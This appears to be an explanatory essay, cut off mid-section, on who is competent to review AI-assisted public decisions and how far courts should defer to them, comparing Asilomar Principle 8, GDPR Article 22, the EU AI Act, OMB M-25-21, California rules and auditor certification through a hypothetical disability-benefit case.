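# Who Is Competent to Review AI Decisions, and Should Courts Defer to AI Outputs?

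## Where the phrase "competent human authority" comes from and what it leaves open

Courts and government agencies now base decisions on the output of AI systems, such as a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend, a classification of a tax return as suspicious, or a recommendation to stop a payment. An official may check that output before the decision takes effect, and the person affected may later ask a court to review it. The official needs enough knowledge to notice a mistake and the power to correct it. The judge needs to decide how much weight to give a conclusion that a machine reached and an official adopted. Judges faced a version of that problem long before computers, when deciding how far to trust the conclusions of expert officials.

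An early and widely endorsed text on the matter is Principle 8, "Judicial Transparency", of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The principle is a single sentence, which states that "any involvement by an autonomous system in judicial decision-making should provide a satisfactory ...". It has no accompanying commentary or definitions.

### Who wrote it and what force it has

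The Future of Life Institute is a think tank, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from technology. In January 2017 it brought AI researchers, executives, economists, lawyers and philosophers to the Asilomar conference grounds in California. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting. Staff read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology, and condensed it into a draft. Before the meeting, they surveyed the attendees and revised the draft. At the meeting, small groups rewrote it again, in several cases producing competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then polled everyone on every version and ended with 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of the participants.

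The principles are voluntary. Anyone may sign them, and 5,720 people have. The signatories include Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018).

That endorsement is the nearest the principles have come to official standing in the United States. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) is a concurrent resolution, a statement of opinion by both houses that creates no legal duty. It reprints all 23 principles word for word and supports them as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. Nobody voted against it. When a member proposed renewing the resolution five years later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) reported his remark that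 the principles are "not legally binding" but provide a useful framework. The renewal, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), passed the Assembly 74 to 0, went to a Senate committee on 23 August 2023 and never left it. California therefore endorsed Principle 8 once, in 2018, without defining any of its terms.

### The words without definitions

Some of the uncertainty comes from the words "autonomous" and "judicial" in the first half of the sentence. When the principles came out, GeekWire connected this one with the controversy over programs that advise judges on criminal sentences. Such a program advises and the judge decides, so it is debatable whether the program counts as "autonomous". Francesca Rossi, an IBM researcher who signed the principles, raised the same difficulty about Principle 10, on human values. She wanted it to cover systems that work closely with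 people, including those where a human makes the final decision. "Judicial" is narrower still. Agencies decide many claims for benefits, visas and licences, and on a plain reading Principle 8 does not apply to any of them. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) called the two transparency principles helpful but "much too narrow", though he was worried about advanced AI acting on society at large.

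Whether an explanation is "satisfactory" depends on who receives it. A defendant, a judge and a statistician want different things from an explanation, and one that satisfies the statistician may be useless to the defendant. *Notice and Explanation*, part of the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, says that the person affected should get explanations that are "clear, timely, and accessible". Principle 8 instead directs the explanation to an authority.

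Technology also limits how good the explanation can be. Cavani (2026), in *AI in justice*, argues that a system built for accurate prediction inevitably becomes harder to explain. "Inevitably" is probably too strong, since a clerk can follow a simple points score by hand, and such a score may predict well enough for the job. But for complex models, accuracy does conflict with ease of explanation, and the word "satisfactory" leaves open how much accuracy to give up for an explanation that people can follow, or how rough an explanation to accept.

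"Auditable" describes the explanation, not the system. An explanation can be clear and plausible but false. A reader can check whether it agrees with the case file, but someone would have to examine the system to find out whether it accurately describes what the computer did, and the sentence gives no one the right to do that.

"Competent" has two meanings. In everyday English, a competent person has the knowledge and skill for the task. In legal English, and especially in European law, a "competent authority" is the body with jurisdiction over a matter, regardless of its staff's expertise. Principle 8 could therefore mean either an expert or a human official with jurisdiction. In the Chinese text of a bilingual edition of the *Asilomar AI Principles* on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website, experts in the relevant field are to accept the explanation. The translator chose the everyday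 meaning of "competent" and changed "auditable" to something closer to "acceptable".

From here on, competence means the knowledge and training needed to judge whether an output is right, and authority means the legal and practical power to overrule it. A junior clerk may have the authority to overrule an output but lack the competence to judge it, while an outside statistician may be in the opposite position. Principle 8 calls for both but includes no measure of either.

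The wording also leaves open who must provide the explanation. Its grammatical subject is the "involvement", so no court, agency or software company has the duty. It specifies no consequence if no explanation is given or if the authority finds it poor.

In *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Federation of German Scientists, Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018) complained that the principles use "numerous undefined legal terms" and asked who has the right to define them. For the courts, they proposed that a higher body staffed only by people should review a case whenever a party objects or appeals. They also proposed training judges, prosecutors, lawyers and court staff, including on the dangers of "blind" faith in technology. Their proposal thus ties "authority" to an institution and "competence" to education. They had little confidence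 in this solution, however, and for the time being leaned towards a general ban on AI in judicial proceedings.

### Rule by experts?

Richard Stevens, an American litigation lawyer and a fellow of the Discovery Institute's Walter Bradley Center, interprets the same gaps as a grab for power. In Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* he argues that the principle, which he numbers 7, foresees an "AI systems-Experts-Government Complex" in charge of justice. In this arrangement, experts build the system, other experts review the results, and officials act on them, but the accused, and perhaps the accused's lawyer, cannot follow the computation. He contrasts this with English-speaking courts, where judges ordinarily give reasons, the public can usually read them, and a losing party can often appeal to a separate body. In his view, publicity and appeal make an explanation satisfactory. He adds that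 people who believe AI reasons better than individuals are badly placed to tell the AI it is wrong.

Part of Stevens's criticism goes further than the text supports. Principle 8 doesn't require the authority to be a technical expert or a friend of the system's designers, and an appeal court that publishes its reasons would easily qualify. But the principle doesn't rule out Stevens's version either. It doesn't require the authority to be independent of whoever built or bought the system, or the explanation to be public, and it includes no role for the person who loses. Stevens is right that these safeguards are missing and that ordinary litigants rely on them.

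Critics with quite different politics have made a related complaint about how the principles were written. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, trace the format to a 1975 meeting at the same site, where about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, worked out safety rules for their own research on recombinant DNA. The 2017 conference was also by invitation. Blue and Hogan object to letting the people who develop a technology set the terms on which everyone else then discusses it, though not to statements of principle as such. Rehbein (2018), in *Die „Asilomar AI Principles“ zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*, adds that the 90% voting threshold lets a minority of just over a tenth block anything strict. His example is autonomous weapons, where the final list warns against an arms race but contains no ban. A minority that size could also have blocked a tougher rule for courts,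 although there is no record that anyone at Asilomar proposed one.

The threshold is also the best defence of the vague wording. A text that needs the support of nine in ten people from many countries and professions will not define "competent" in a way that fits one country's courts. Legal systems differ on who hears appeals, how judges are trained and whether lay people sit in judgment. A definition written in January 2017 would also have dated quickly. Law often uses open words such as "reasonable" and lets courts and regulators work out their meaning case by case. Some bodies are now doing that for AI. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals* starts from broad AI principles, adds the principles of justice that courts already follow, and proposes guidance for courts in the Australian state of Victoria.

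That defence works for a declaration, but not once a legislature, an agency or a vendor cites the declaration as a safeguard. Someone then has to decide who counts as competent, and the declaration's wording allows either a strict standard or a meaningless one. Stevens asks three questions that the wording leaves open: who is competent, "what is the standard of review", and whether courts will presume the AI's decision correct, as he says federal courts do with the decisions of federal agencies. These are good questions regardless of the politics around them, and they are easier to examine through a specific case.

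### A disability benefit, a caseworker and a court

Suppose a welfare agency uses a model to go through the files of people who receive disability benefits. The model recommends ending one woman's benefits. A caseworker opens her file, reads the recommendation and approves it two minutes later. The payments stop. The woman loses her appeals within the agency and goes to court.

The caseworker is a *reviewer*, a person who checks an individual AI-based decision and may change it. She has to find out whether this recommendation is right for this woman, including whether the model had the latest medical report and whether that report supports the conclusion.

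An *auditor* examines the whole system, including its data, error rates, testing and monitoring. Suppose an auditor finds that 5% of the model's recommendations to end a benefit are wrong. If the model makes 10,000 such recommendations, 500 people could lose money they are entitled to, but the audit cannot show whether this woman is one of them. If the caseworker notices that the model misread a doctor's letter, she can correct that file, but she cannot tell whether the same mistake affects thousands of others.

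The court reviews the decision last. It can consider both the caseworker's approval and the agency's choice to rely on the model, using any audit as evidence about that choice. It generally works from the *administrative record*, the documents and reasons the agency had when it decided. If the record contains only the model's recommendation and the caseworker's click to approve it, the judge has very little to examine.

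People often offer one of these checks as a substitute for another. If someone asks an agency about the error rate, "a human approved it" doesn't answer the question, and "we had the model audited" doesn't answer the woman who asks about her own file. Principle 8 doesn't distinguish between the checks, since a caseworker, an auditing firm and a judge could each count as a human authority that audits an explanation. It may not even cover her case, because the agency used the model and only the output reached the court.

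The rest of the vocabulary comes from administrative law, the law that governs what public bodies may do. An *agency*, such as the US Social Security Administration, is a government body that carries out a statute. *Judicial review* is a court's examination of whether the agency acted lawfully. The court usually does not decide the matter again.

The *standard of review* is the rule for how closely a court examines an agency's decision. Under *de novo* review, the judge decides the question afresh and gives no weight to the agency's answer. Under the most lenient standard, the judge asks only whether that answer was reasonable. The choice of standard can decide a case. A judge might read the woman's medical file and think it slightly more likely than not that she still cannot work. Under *de novo* review, the judge would restore her benefit. Under a lenient standard, the same judge may have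 to let the agency's decision stand because a reasonable official could have decided that she can work.

*Deference* means giving another body's conclusion more weight than its reasons alone would support, because of who reached it or how. The best-known American example is the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled the doctrine in 2024.

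The *burden of proof* determines which side has to convince the court, and so which side loses when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. A *presumption* is an assumption that the court keeps until someone gives it sufficient grounds to drop it. If the court presumed that the model's output was correct, the woman would have to supply those grounds. She may be unable to do so if the company that sold the model keeps its design secret, and she would then lose without anyone having shown that the model was right.

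Stevens's third question combines deference and presumption, which are two different things. Good enough evidence defeats a presumption, but deference can still apply after the judge has heard all the evidence, because it affects how the judge treats the agency's conclusion.

Put to the woman's case, his questions come out like this:

- **Who was fit to check the output?** The caseworker had the file and, on paper, the power to refuse. Two minutes is no proof that she lacked the knowledge, but it is a reason to doubt that she used it. A doctor might have judged the medical evidence better, and a statistician the model.
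- **How closely should the court look?** It could confine itself to whether the agency followed its procedures and gave a rational explanation. It could reopen the medical question, or go further and examine the model.
- **Should the court presume the output right?** If it does, the woman must find the error, probably without access to the system that made it. If it does not, the agency may have to defend its model in case after case, at a cost that could eat up the savings it bought the model for.

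## What the law requires of a person who reviews an AI decision

The caseworker who stopped the woman's disability benefit had a job title, a login and two minutes with the file. Several laws and official instructions in Europe and the United States cover people in positions like hers. Most of them rely on words such as "competence", "authority" or "meaningful", and few define those words. To compare the rules, it helps to list what she would need in order to catch a wrong recommendation:

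1. Subject knowledge. She can follow a medical report and knows when the benefit rules treat a person as unable to work.
2. Understanding of the system. She knows what the recommendation means, what data the model used and where it tends to go wrong.
3. Access to the evidence. She can see the whole file, including anything the model didn't have.
4. Power to overrule. She can refuse the recommendation, and the refusal takes effect.
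5. Time and freedom from pressure. She has long enough to read the file, and disagreeing with the model doesn't count against her.

Competence, in the narrow sense used so far, consists of subject knowledge and an understanding of the system, while authority is the power to overrule. A reviewer also needs evidence and time, which depend on the employer, and training cannot make up for their absence. For example, a doctor who knows the model well will still miss the latest medical report if nobody put it in the file.

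Some rules require an organisation to have a suitable person check AI decisions. Others restrict only decisions that a machine makes alone, so they do not apply when a suitable person reviews the decision. An organisation therefore benefits from claiming that a human was involved, and the effect of these narrower rules depends largely on how closely regulators or courts examine that claim.

### When a reviewer takes the decision outside the rule

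Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly agreed to it, or a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, and can also give their own view and contest the decision.

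The EU's national data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, rejected a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22, which would let an organisation avoid the article by having someone approve every automated decision without reviewing it. Under their guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018, human oversight counts only if it is more than a token gesture. It has to come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the Working Party, endorsed the guidelines, but they don't bind courts and don't specify what kind of competence the reviewer needs.

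If the welfare agency were in an EU country, the caseworker would meet the requirement for authority, at least on paper. She would probably not meet the requirement to consider the data, because nobody can read a medical file of any real length in two minutes. If she didn't, the decision would count as solely automated despite her approval, and the agency would need a law that authorises such decisions and protects the people affected.

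The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

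The Court disagreed and held that calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the lender were treated as making a decision, because the woman could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the score.

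After SCHUFA, how much the output influenced the decision matters more than whose name is on it. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a judge in the disability case would probably want to know how often caseworkers refuse the model's recommendations. A high rate of agreement proves little by itself, since careful reviewers would also agree with an accurate model. It is more informative when it can be compared with a known error rate. Suppose, as before, that 5% of the recommendations to end a benefit are wrong, and that a caseworker has approved 100 in a row. If the errors fall at random, the chance that all 100 were right is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%, so she has almost certainly approved at least one wrong recommendation.

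SCHUFA is only partly like the woman's case, though. The credit bureau and the lender in SCHUFA were separate companies, but here the agency both uses the model and makes the decision, so she at least knows whom to ask. The cases are more alike if an outside company runs the model and keeps its design secret.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten this part of it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, which took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The test doesn't mention competence, training or the power to overrule. Ministers can make regulations about what counts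 as meaningful, so a future government could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act.

The British wording does help on timing, because the human has to be involved in *taking* the decision. This suggests that a later appeal can't turn an automated decision into a human one. The Act also permits many more solely automated decisions than the EU does, provided that the organisation informs people, lets them respond and lets them contest the result with a human. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as the woman's medical file. In Britain, much would therefore depend on whether two minutes of a caseworker's attention were "meaningful", and the Act gives a judge little guidance on that.

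California's privacy regulator has written a more specific test, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes in its summary of the rules. The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making, including cases where a business uses an output to decide "without human involvement". To count as involved, a person has to know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. The test doesn't require knowledge of the subject, so a loan officer who understands the score but knows little about lending could pass.

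An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[d]" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) explains that the agency narrowed this definition to focus on riskier uses and simplify compliance, after public comments in favour of narrowing. The draft rules on businesses' mandatory risk assessments also included language on evaluating the need for human involvement, which the agency deleted. It removed criminal justice, insurance and essential goods and services from the definition of a significant decision, and left itself free to revisit both definitions later.

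Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business whose reviewer passes the test for every significant decision has no duties under this part of the rules. A business without such a reviewer may still automate the decision, but it must notify people beforehand, give them information about the system's logic on request and, as a rule, let them opt out. According to Lowenstein Sandler (2025), another law firm, the opt-out isn't necessary if people can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. A business can therefore make the initial decisions without a qualified reviewer and provide one only for people who appeal.

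The Californian rules do not apply to the disability caseworker, because they cover businesses and she works for a government agency. If she worked for a business, the two minutes she spends would be a problem under the requirement to review and analyse, and her employer would have to show that she knew how to interpret the model's recommendation.

### When the law requires a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems. Its aim, as quoted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Article 26(2) requires the organisations that use such systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes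 systems that public authorities use to decide whether to grant, reduce or withdraw benefits, so the article would cover the caseworker if she worked in the EU.

Article 26(2) lists competence and training separately, so someone who reviews decisions based on medical reports must be able to follow those reports and must also be trained in the software. "Support" could include a manageable caseload, though a deployer could also argue that a help desk satisfies it. The word "necessary" makes these requirements depend on the task, and the article doesn't specify a degree, exam or number of hours.

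Compliance with a standard this open is hard to prove or disprove. The IAPP, a professional association for people who work in privacy, reports that teams point to an organisational chart as evidence of compliance with Article 26(2) and assume this is enough. A chart can show who has authority, but not what that person knows. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The caseworker would pass a checklist if she attended her training. In an experiment, an inspector could add wrong recommendations to her queue and count how many she stops.

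Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. If each reviewer alone would catch half of the false matches, two who judge independently would catch three quarters, since only a quarter would get past both. Most of that gain disappears if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and trusts it. The disability model doesn't identify anyone, so Article 14(5) wouldn't give the woman a second reviewer, even though losing her income may hurt her more than a brief police stop after a false match.

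Neither article binds deployers yet. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including benefits models, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days before that date and postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date has moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed duties. Until December 2027, a European in the woman's position would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

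The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require organisations to *ensure* that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead requires them to take measures that *support* the development of that knowledge. The preamble gives the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. The new wording requires only an effort, so an agency can comply by offering the caseworker a decent course, even if she learns little from it. If the model she uses counts as high-risk, the stricter wording of Article 26(2) will still apply to her from December 2027.

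For federal agencies in the United States, the closest equivalent is memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety, "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision". An agency therefore can't avoid these requirements merely by adding a person, as a business can under California's privacy rules. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including deciding whether someone remains eligible for an ongoing benefit.

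If the woman's benefit came from a federal agency, that presumption would cover the model. The agency could try to rebut it by arguing that the principal basis for the decision was the caseworker's own reading of the file rather than the recommendation. An official would have to put that conclusion in writing for the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency would have to publish a summary of it. The argument would be difficult to make because the caseworker spends only two minutes on each file.

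Agencies must train, assess and oversee the people who operate high-impact AI so that those people can "interpret and act on" its output. The training must be specific to the system and how the agency uses it, so a general course on AI wouldn't be enough for the caseworker. Agencies must also provide suitable human oversight and, "when appropriate", timely human review and a chance to appeal, for which they may adapt an existing appeals process. The woman had appeals within the agency, so the agency could claim to have met this requirement, but OMB set no standard for what the person who hears an appeal must know about the model.

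The memorandum gave agencies 365 days, until April 2026, to put these practices in place or stop using any AI that lacked them. Small pilot programmes are exempt. The Chief AI Officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risks or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid.

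California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, is narrower and much more specific about who the reviewer must be. It applies to health plans and health insurers that use software to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

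The words "specific clinical issues" matter because a licence shows only general medical qualification, and a licensed dermatologist may know little about spinal surgery. SB 1120 doesn't apply to a welfare agency that stops a cash benefit. If it did, the caseworker wouldn't qualify as a reviewer unless she was a clinician with relevant experience. But a clinician could meet these requirements without knowing anything about the software whose recommendation she is reviewing.

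### The rules side by side

| Rule | Subject knowledge | Understanding of the system | Access to the evidence | Power to overrule | Time and freedom from pressure | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | "Competence", kind not stated | Not separately | Yes, all relevant data | Yes | No | May 2018 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | February 2026 |
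| California Privacy Protection Agency rules | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | "Competence", kind not stated | Yes, through "training" | Not stated | Yes | Perhaps, through "support" | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | No | Yes, for the specific system | Not stated | Implied by "intervention" | No | April 2026 |
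| California SB 1120 | Yes, in the clinical issue | No | Yes | Yes | No | 1 January 2025 |

The most common requirement is the power to overrule the decision. It is also the easiest to satisfy on paper, since an employer can grant it in a job description. The rules barely address how much time a reviewer should have. A legal minimum of, say, 20 minutes would waste effort on easy cases without guaranteeing any thought on hard ones, which is a reasonable argument against setting one. Legislators could instead have required employers to record how long reviews take, or to set caseloads that leave time for a proper reading, but none of these rules does either.

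Pressure at work can discourage a reviewer from using her power to overrule, even if she formally keeps it. Suppose the caseworker can approve a recommendation with one click but has to write a page of reasons to refuse it, and her manager counts how many files she closes each day. She still has the authority that the EU and Californian rules require, but she has a strong incentive not to use it. A regulator who reads only her job description and training certificate will miss that incentive.

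The rules' gaps on subject knowledge are easier to defend, because agencies already have hiring standards for caseworkers and a rule about AI needn't repeat them. This defence is weaker if an agency hires cheaper, less experienced staff because the model now does the difficult part of the work. Of the six rules, only SB 1120 clearly prevents that.

### Doctors, statisticians and panels

The rules in the table also require different kinds of expertise. SB 1120 requires knowledge of medicine but not of software, while California's privacy rules and the federal memorandum do roughly the opposite. Whether this difference matters depends on the kind of mistake the reviewer needs to catch.

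A doctor can spot a misread letter without knowing how the model works, but other mistakes don't show up in a single file. Suppose the agency trained the model on past cases in which it had ended benefits, and many of those people had lost their benefits because they didn't answer a letter. The model may have learned to treat silence as a sign of recovery. A statistician could discover this by examining the training data, but a doctor reviewing one file would see only a recommendation and some plausible reasons.

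Some mistakes can be found only if a statistician and a doctor talk to each other. Suppose the model gives great weight to a gap in treatment as a sign that the patient has got better. The statistician can measure that weight but may think it sensible. The doctor knows that patients with certain chronic conditions stop seeing a doctor because nothing more can be done for them, but cannot tell that the model relies on the gap.

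One person can occasionally do both jobs, since some doctors have training in statistics and a simple points score takes an afternoon to understand. But an agency that uses a complex model on thousands of files is unlikely to find enough such people. It could use a panel instead, but that would be expensive, and the agency probably bought the model to avoid that kind of expense. If a doctor, a statistician and a benefits specialist spent one hour together on each of 10,000 recommendations, they would work 30,000 hours in total, roughly what 17 full-time staff work in a year.

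The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, suggested a cheaper arrangement in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), its guidance on autonomous and intelligent systems. Under its principle of competence, a system's makers specify the knowledge and skill needed to operate it safely and effectively, and operators keep to that specification. Operators needn't be experts in every relevant field, but they should have access to people with the expertise they lack. At the benefits agency, the vendor would have to state, for example, that a user must be able to judge whether a medical report is out of date. The caseworker would handle ordinary files herself and pass difficult ones to a doctor or a statistician.

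The maker of a system is well placed to specify the skills its operators need because it usually knows the system's weak points best, but it also has a commercial interest in what it specifies. A vendor can make its product cheaper to use by asking for only modest skills, or ask for unrealistic ones and blame the operator when something goes wrong. The IEEE's principle is voluntary, so a buyer who wants protection against either would have to put that protection in the contract or have someone else check the specification.

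Federal agencies already have panels of a sort. M-25-21 required the larger agencies to set up AI governance boards. The boards had to include people from fields such as data, statistics, law, privacy and civil rights and, when relevant, officials from the programme that uses the AI. Before an agency deploys a high-impact system, someone inside the agency who didn't help develop it must also review the assessment of its effects. These people are closer to auditors than to reviewers, so they could discover that the model misuses gaps in treatment, but they wouldn't see the woman's file.

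So a workable division of labor would have the mixed panel oversee the system and a trained caseworker review each file, with a way for each to contact the other. The panel could warn caseworkers to distrust any recommendation that rests on a gap in treatment. A caseworker who noticed three misread letters in a week could report them, and the panel could check whether the same error affected other people. The federal memorandum requires a weaker form of this reporting. Agencies must give users of the system a way to submit feedback "where appropriate", but no one has to reopen old decisions when the feedback reveals a fault.

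A panel also makes it less clear who is responsible. If the doctor thinks the woman can't work and two colleagues with no medical training outvote him, the panel can get the medical question wrong despite having the right expertise. An agency can avoid both problems by letting each member decide the questions in his or her own field and naming one official who signs the decision and answers for it. That official relies on the doctor for the medicine and the statistician for the model, but needs to know enough about both to notice when their answers conflict.

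## Who certifies reviewers and auditors

The official who signs a panel's decision probably can't judge for herself whether its doctor and statistician know their fields. She relies on whoever vouched for them, such as a medical board or the firm that sent the statistician. There are six common ways to vouch for someone's competence.

| Method | Who decides | By what test | Who can withdraw the status | Who pays |
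|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's word | The employer | Whatever the employer chooses | The employer | The employer |
| Professional licence | A licensing board | Usually a degree, exams and supervised practice | The board | The applicant, through fees |
| Accreditation of an audit body | An accreditation body | Assessment against a published standard | The accreditation body | The audit body, which charges its clients |
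| Public register | A government agency | Sometimes only a complete application | The agency | The auditor, through fees |
| Appointment by statute | A government or legislature | Any qualifications in the statute | Whoever the statute names | Taxpayers |
| Acceptance as an expert witness | A judge | Relevant knowledge and reliable methods | The judge, for that case only | Usually the side that calls the expert |

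Employers usually certify their own reviewers. The federal memorandum M-25-21 and Article 26(2) of the EU's AI Act leave an organisation to judge whether its staff are fit to oversee a system. An employer knows a caseworker's daily work better than an outside examiner does. But a welfare agency that found its caseworker incompetent would have to retrain or replace her, so it has a reason not to assess her closely.

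California's SB 1120 relies on licences instead. State medical boards license and discipline doctors, and can revoke their licences. Most board members are doctors themselves and may go easy on colleagues, but they don't work for the insurer. Statisticians don't need a licence to work, though the American Statistical Association accredits those who apply.

### When a judge or regulator has to understand the system

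Suppose the woman who lost her disability benefit hires a statistician to show that the model treats an unanswered letter as a sign of recovery. In a federal trial, he could qualify as an expert under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", so he wouldn't need a particular degree. Her lawyer would have to convince the judge that the statistician's testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges ask, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it gives wrong answers.

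This is the most specific of the six tests, because the judge asks whether this person can answer this question. But the judge may know no statistics, and the woman has to pay the expert just after losing her income. Federal judges can appoint their own expert, but seldom do. She would also need to submit the statistician's report during her appeals within the agency, because a court that reviews an agency on the administrative record doesn't normally hear new witnesses.

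In Europe, a regulator or judge may have to examine the system directly. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in February 2025, a phone company had refused a customer a contract for ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets. The Court held that the GDPR entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be.

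If a company claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the "competent" supervisory authority or court, meaning the one with jurisdiction. That body weighs the secret against the person's right to know and decides how much to disclose. The Court ruled that national law can't decide the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally denying access when disclosure would endanger a trade secret.

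The authority therefore needs competence in the everyday sense too. Suppose the vendor of a benefits model claims that the weight the model gives to gaps in medical treatment is secret. Officials would have to work out whether that weight explains the woman's result and whether a competitor could profit from knowing it. The GDPR requires the authority's members to have suitable qualifications and experience, particularly in data protection, and requires governments to give the authority enough staff and technical resources. It doesn't require anyone at the authority to understand statistics. The authority or court could consult an expert, but it would then have to decide who qualifies as an expert.

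### Accrediting the organisations that audit

A buyer who can't judge an individual auditor may look for an accredited firm. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Companies can hire a certification body to audit them against the standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for these bodies, including the competence of their audit teams. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, assesses each certification body and can suspend or withdraw its accreditation.

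A certificate of this kind is evidence that a company has procedures and follows them. It doesn't give the error rate of any model, so the vendor of the disability model could hold one even if 5% of the model's recommendations to end a benefit were wrong. Some newer products add technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes one that combines an established type of company controls audit with quarterly tests of AI agents. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in this market's growth.

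The EU gives accreditation legal force through notified bodies, organisations that a member state authorises to check products before they go on sale. Under the AI Act, a national authority designates them and can suspend or withdraw the designation, and the European Commission can investigate doubts about their competence. Notified bodies must be independent of the company whose system they assess, although that company pays for the assessment. They must also have permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI.

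Most stand-alone high-risk systems, however, never go to a notified body. Under the AI Act, the provider of a benefits model does the assessment, so the woman would again have to rely on a company's own word. Among these systems, only biometric ones may need an outside assessment, and their providers can usually avoid it by fully applying recognised European standards.

An outside assessor can also miss problems it has no duty to look for. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that, under the rules then in force, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, although they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. The EU has since made surprise visits compulsory for medical devices.

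In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology preferred starting with the certification of individual professionals to certifying audit processes or accrediting firms, partly because the technical standards those options need were still immature. It proposed a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, with professional certification or registration to follow. This order is sensible because nobody can examine auditors before the field agrees on what they should know, though in the meantime British buyers have to rely on an auditor's reputation.

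### California's register and Illinois's compulsory audit

California is the first American state to regulate who may audit AI, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, one creating a compulsory register and the other a voluntary status with stricter requirements.

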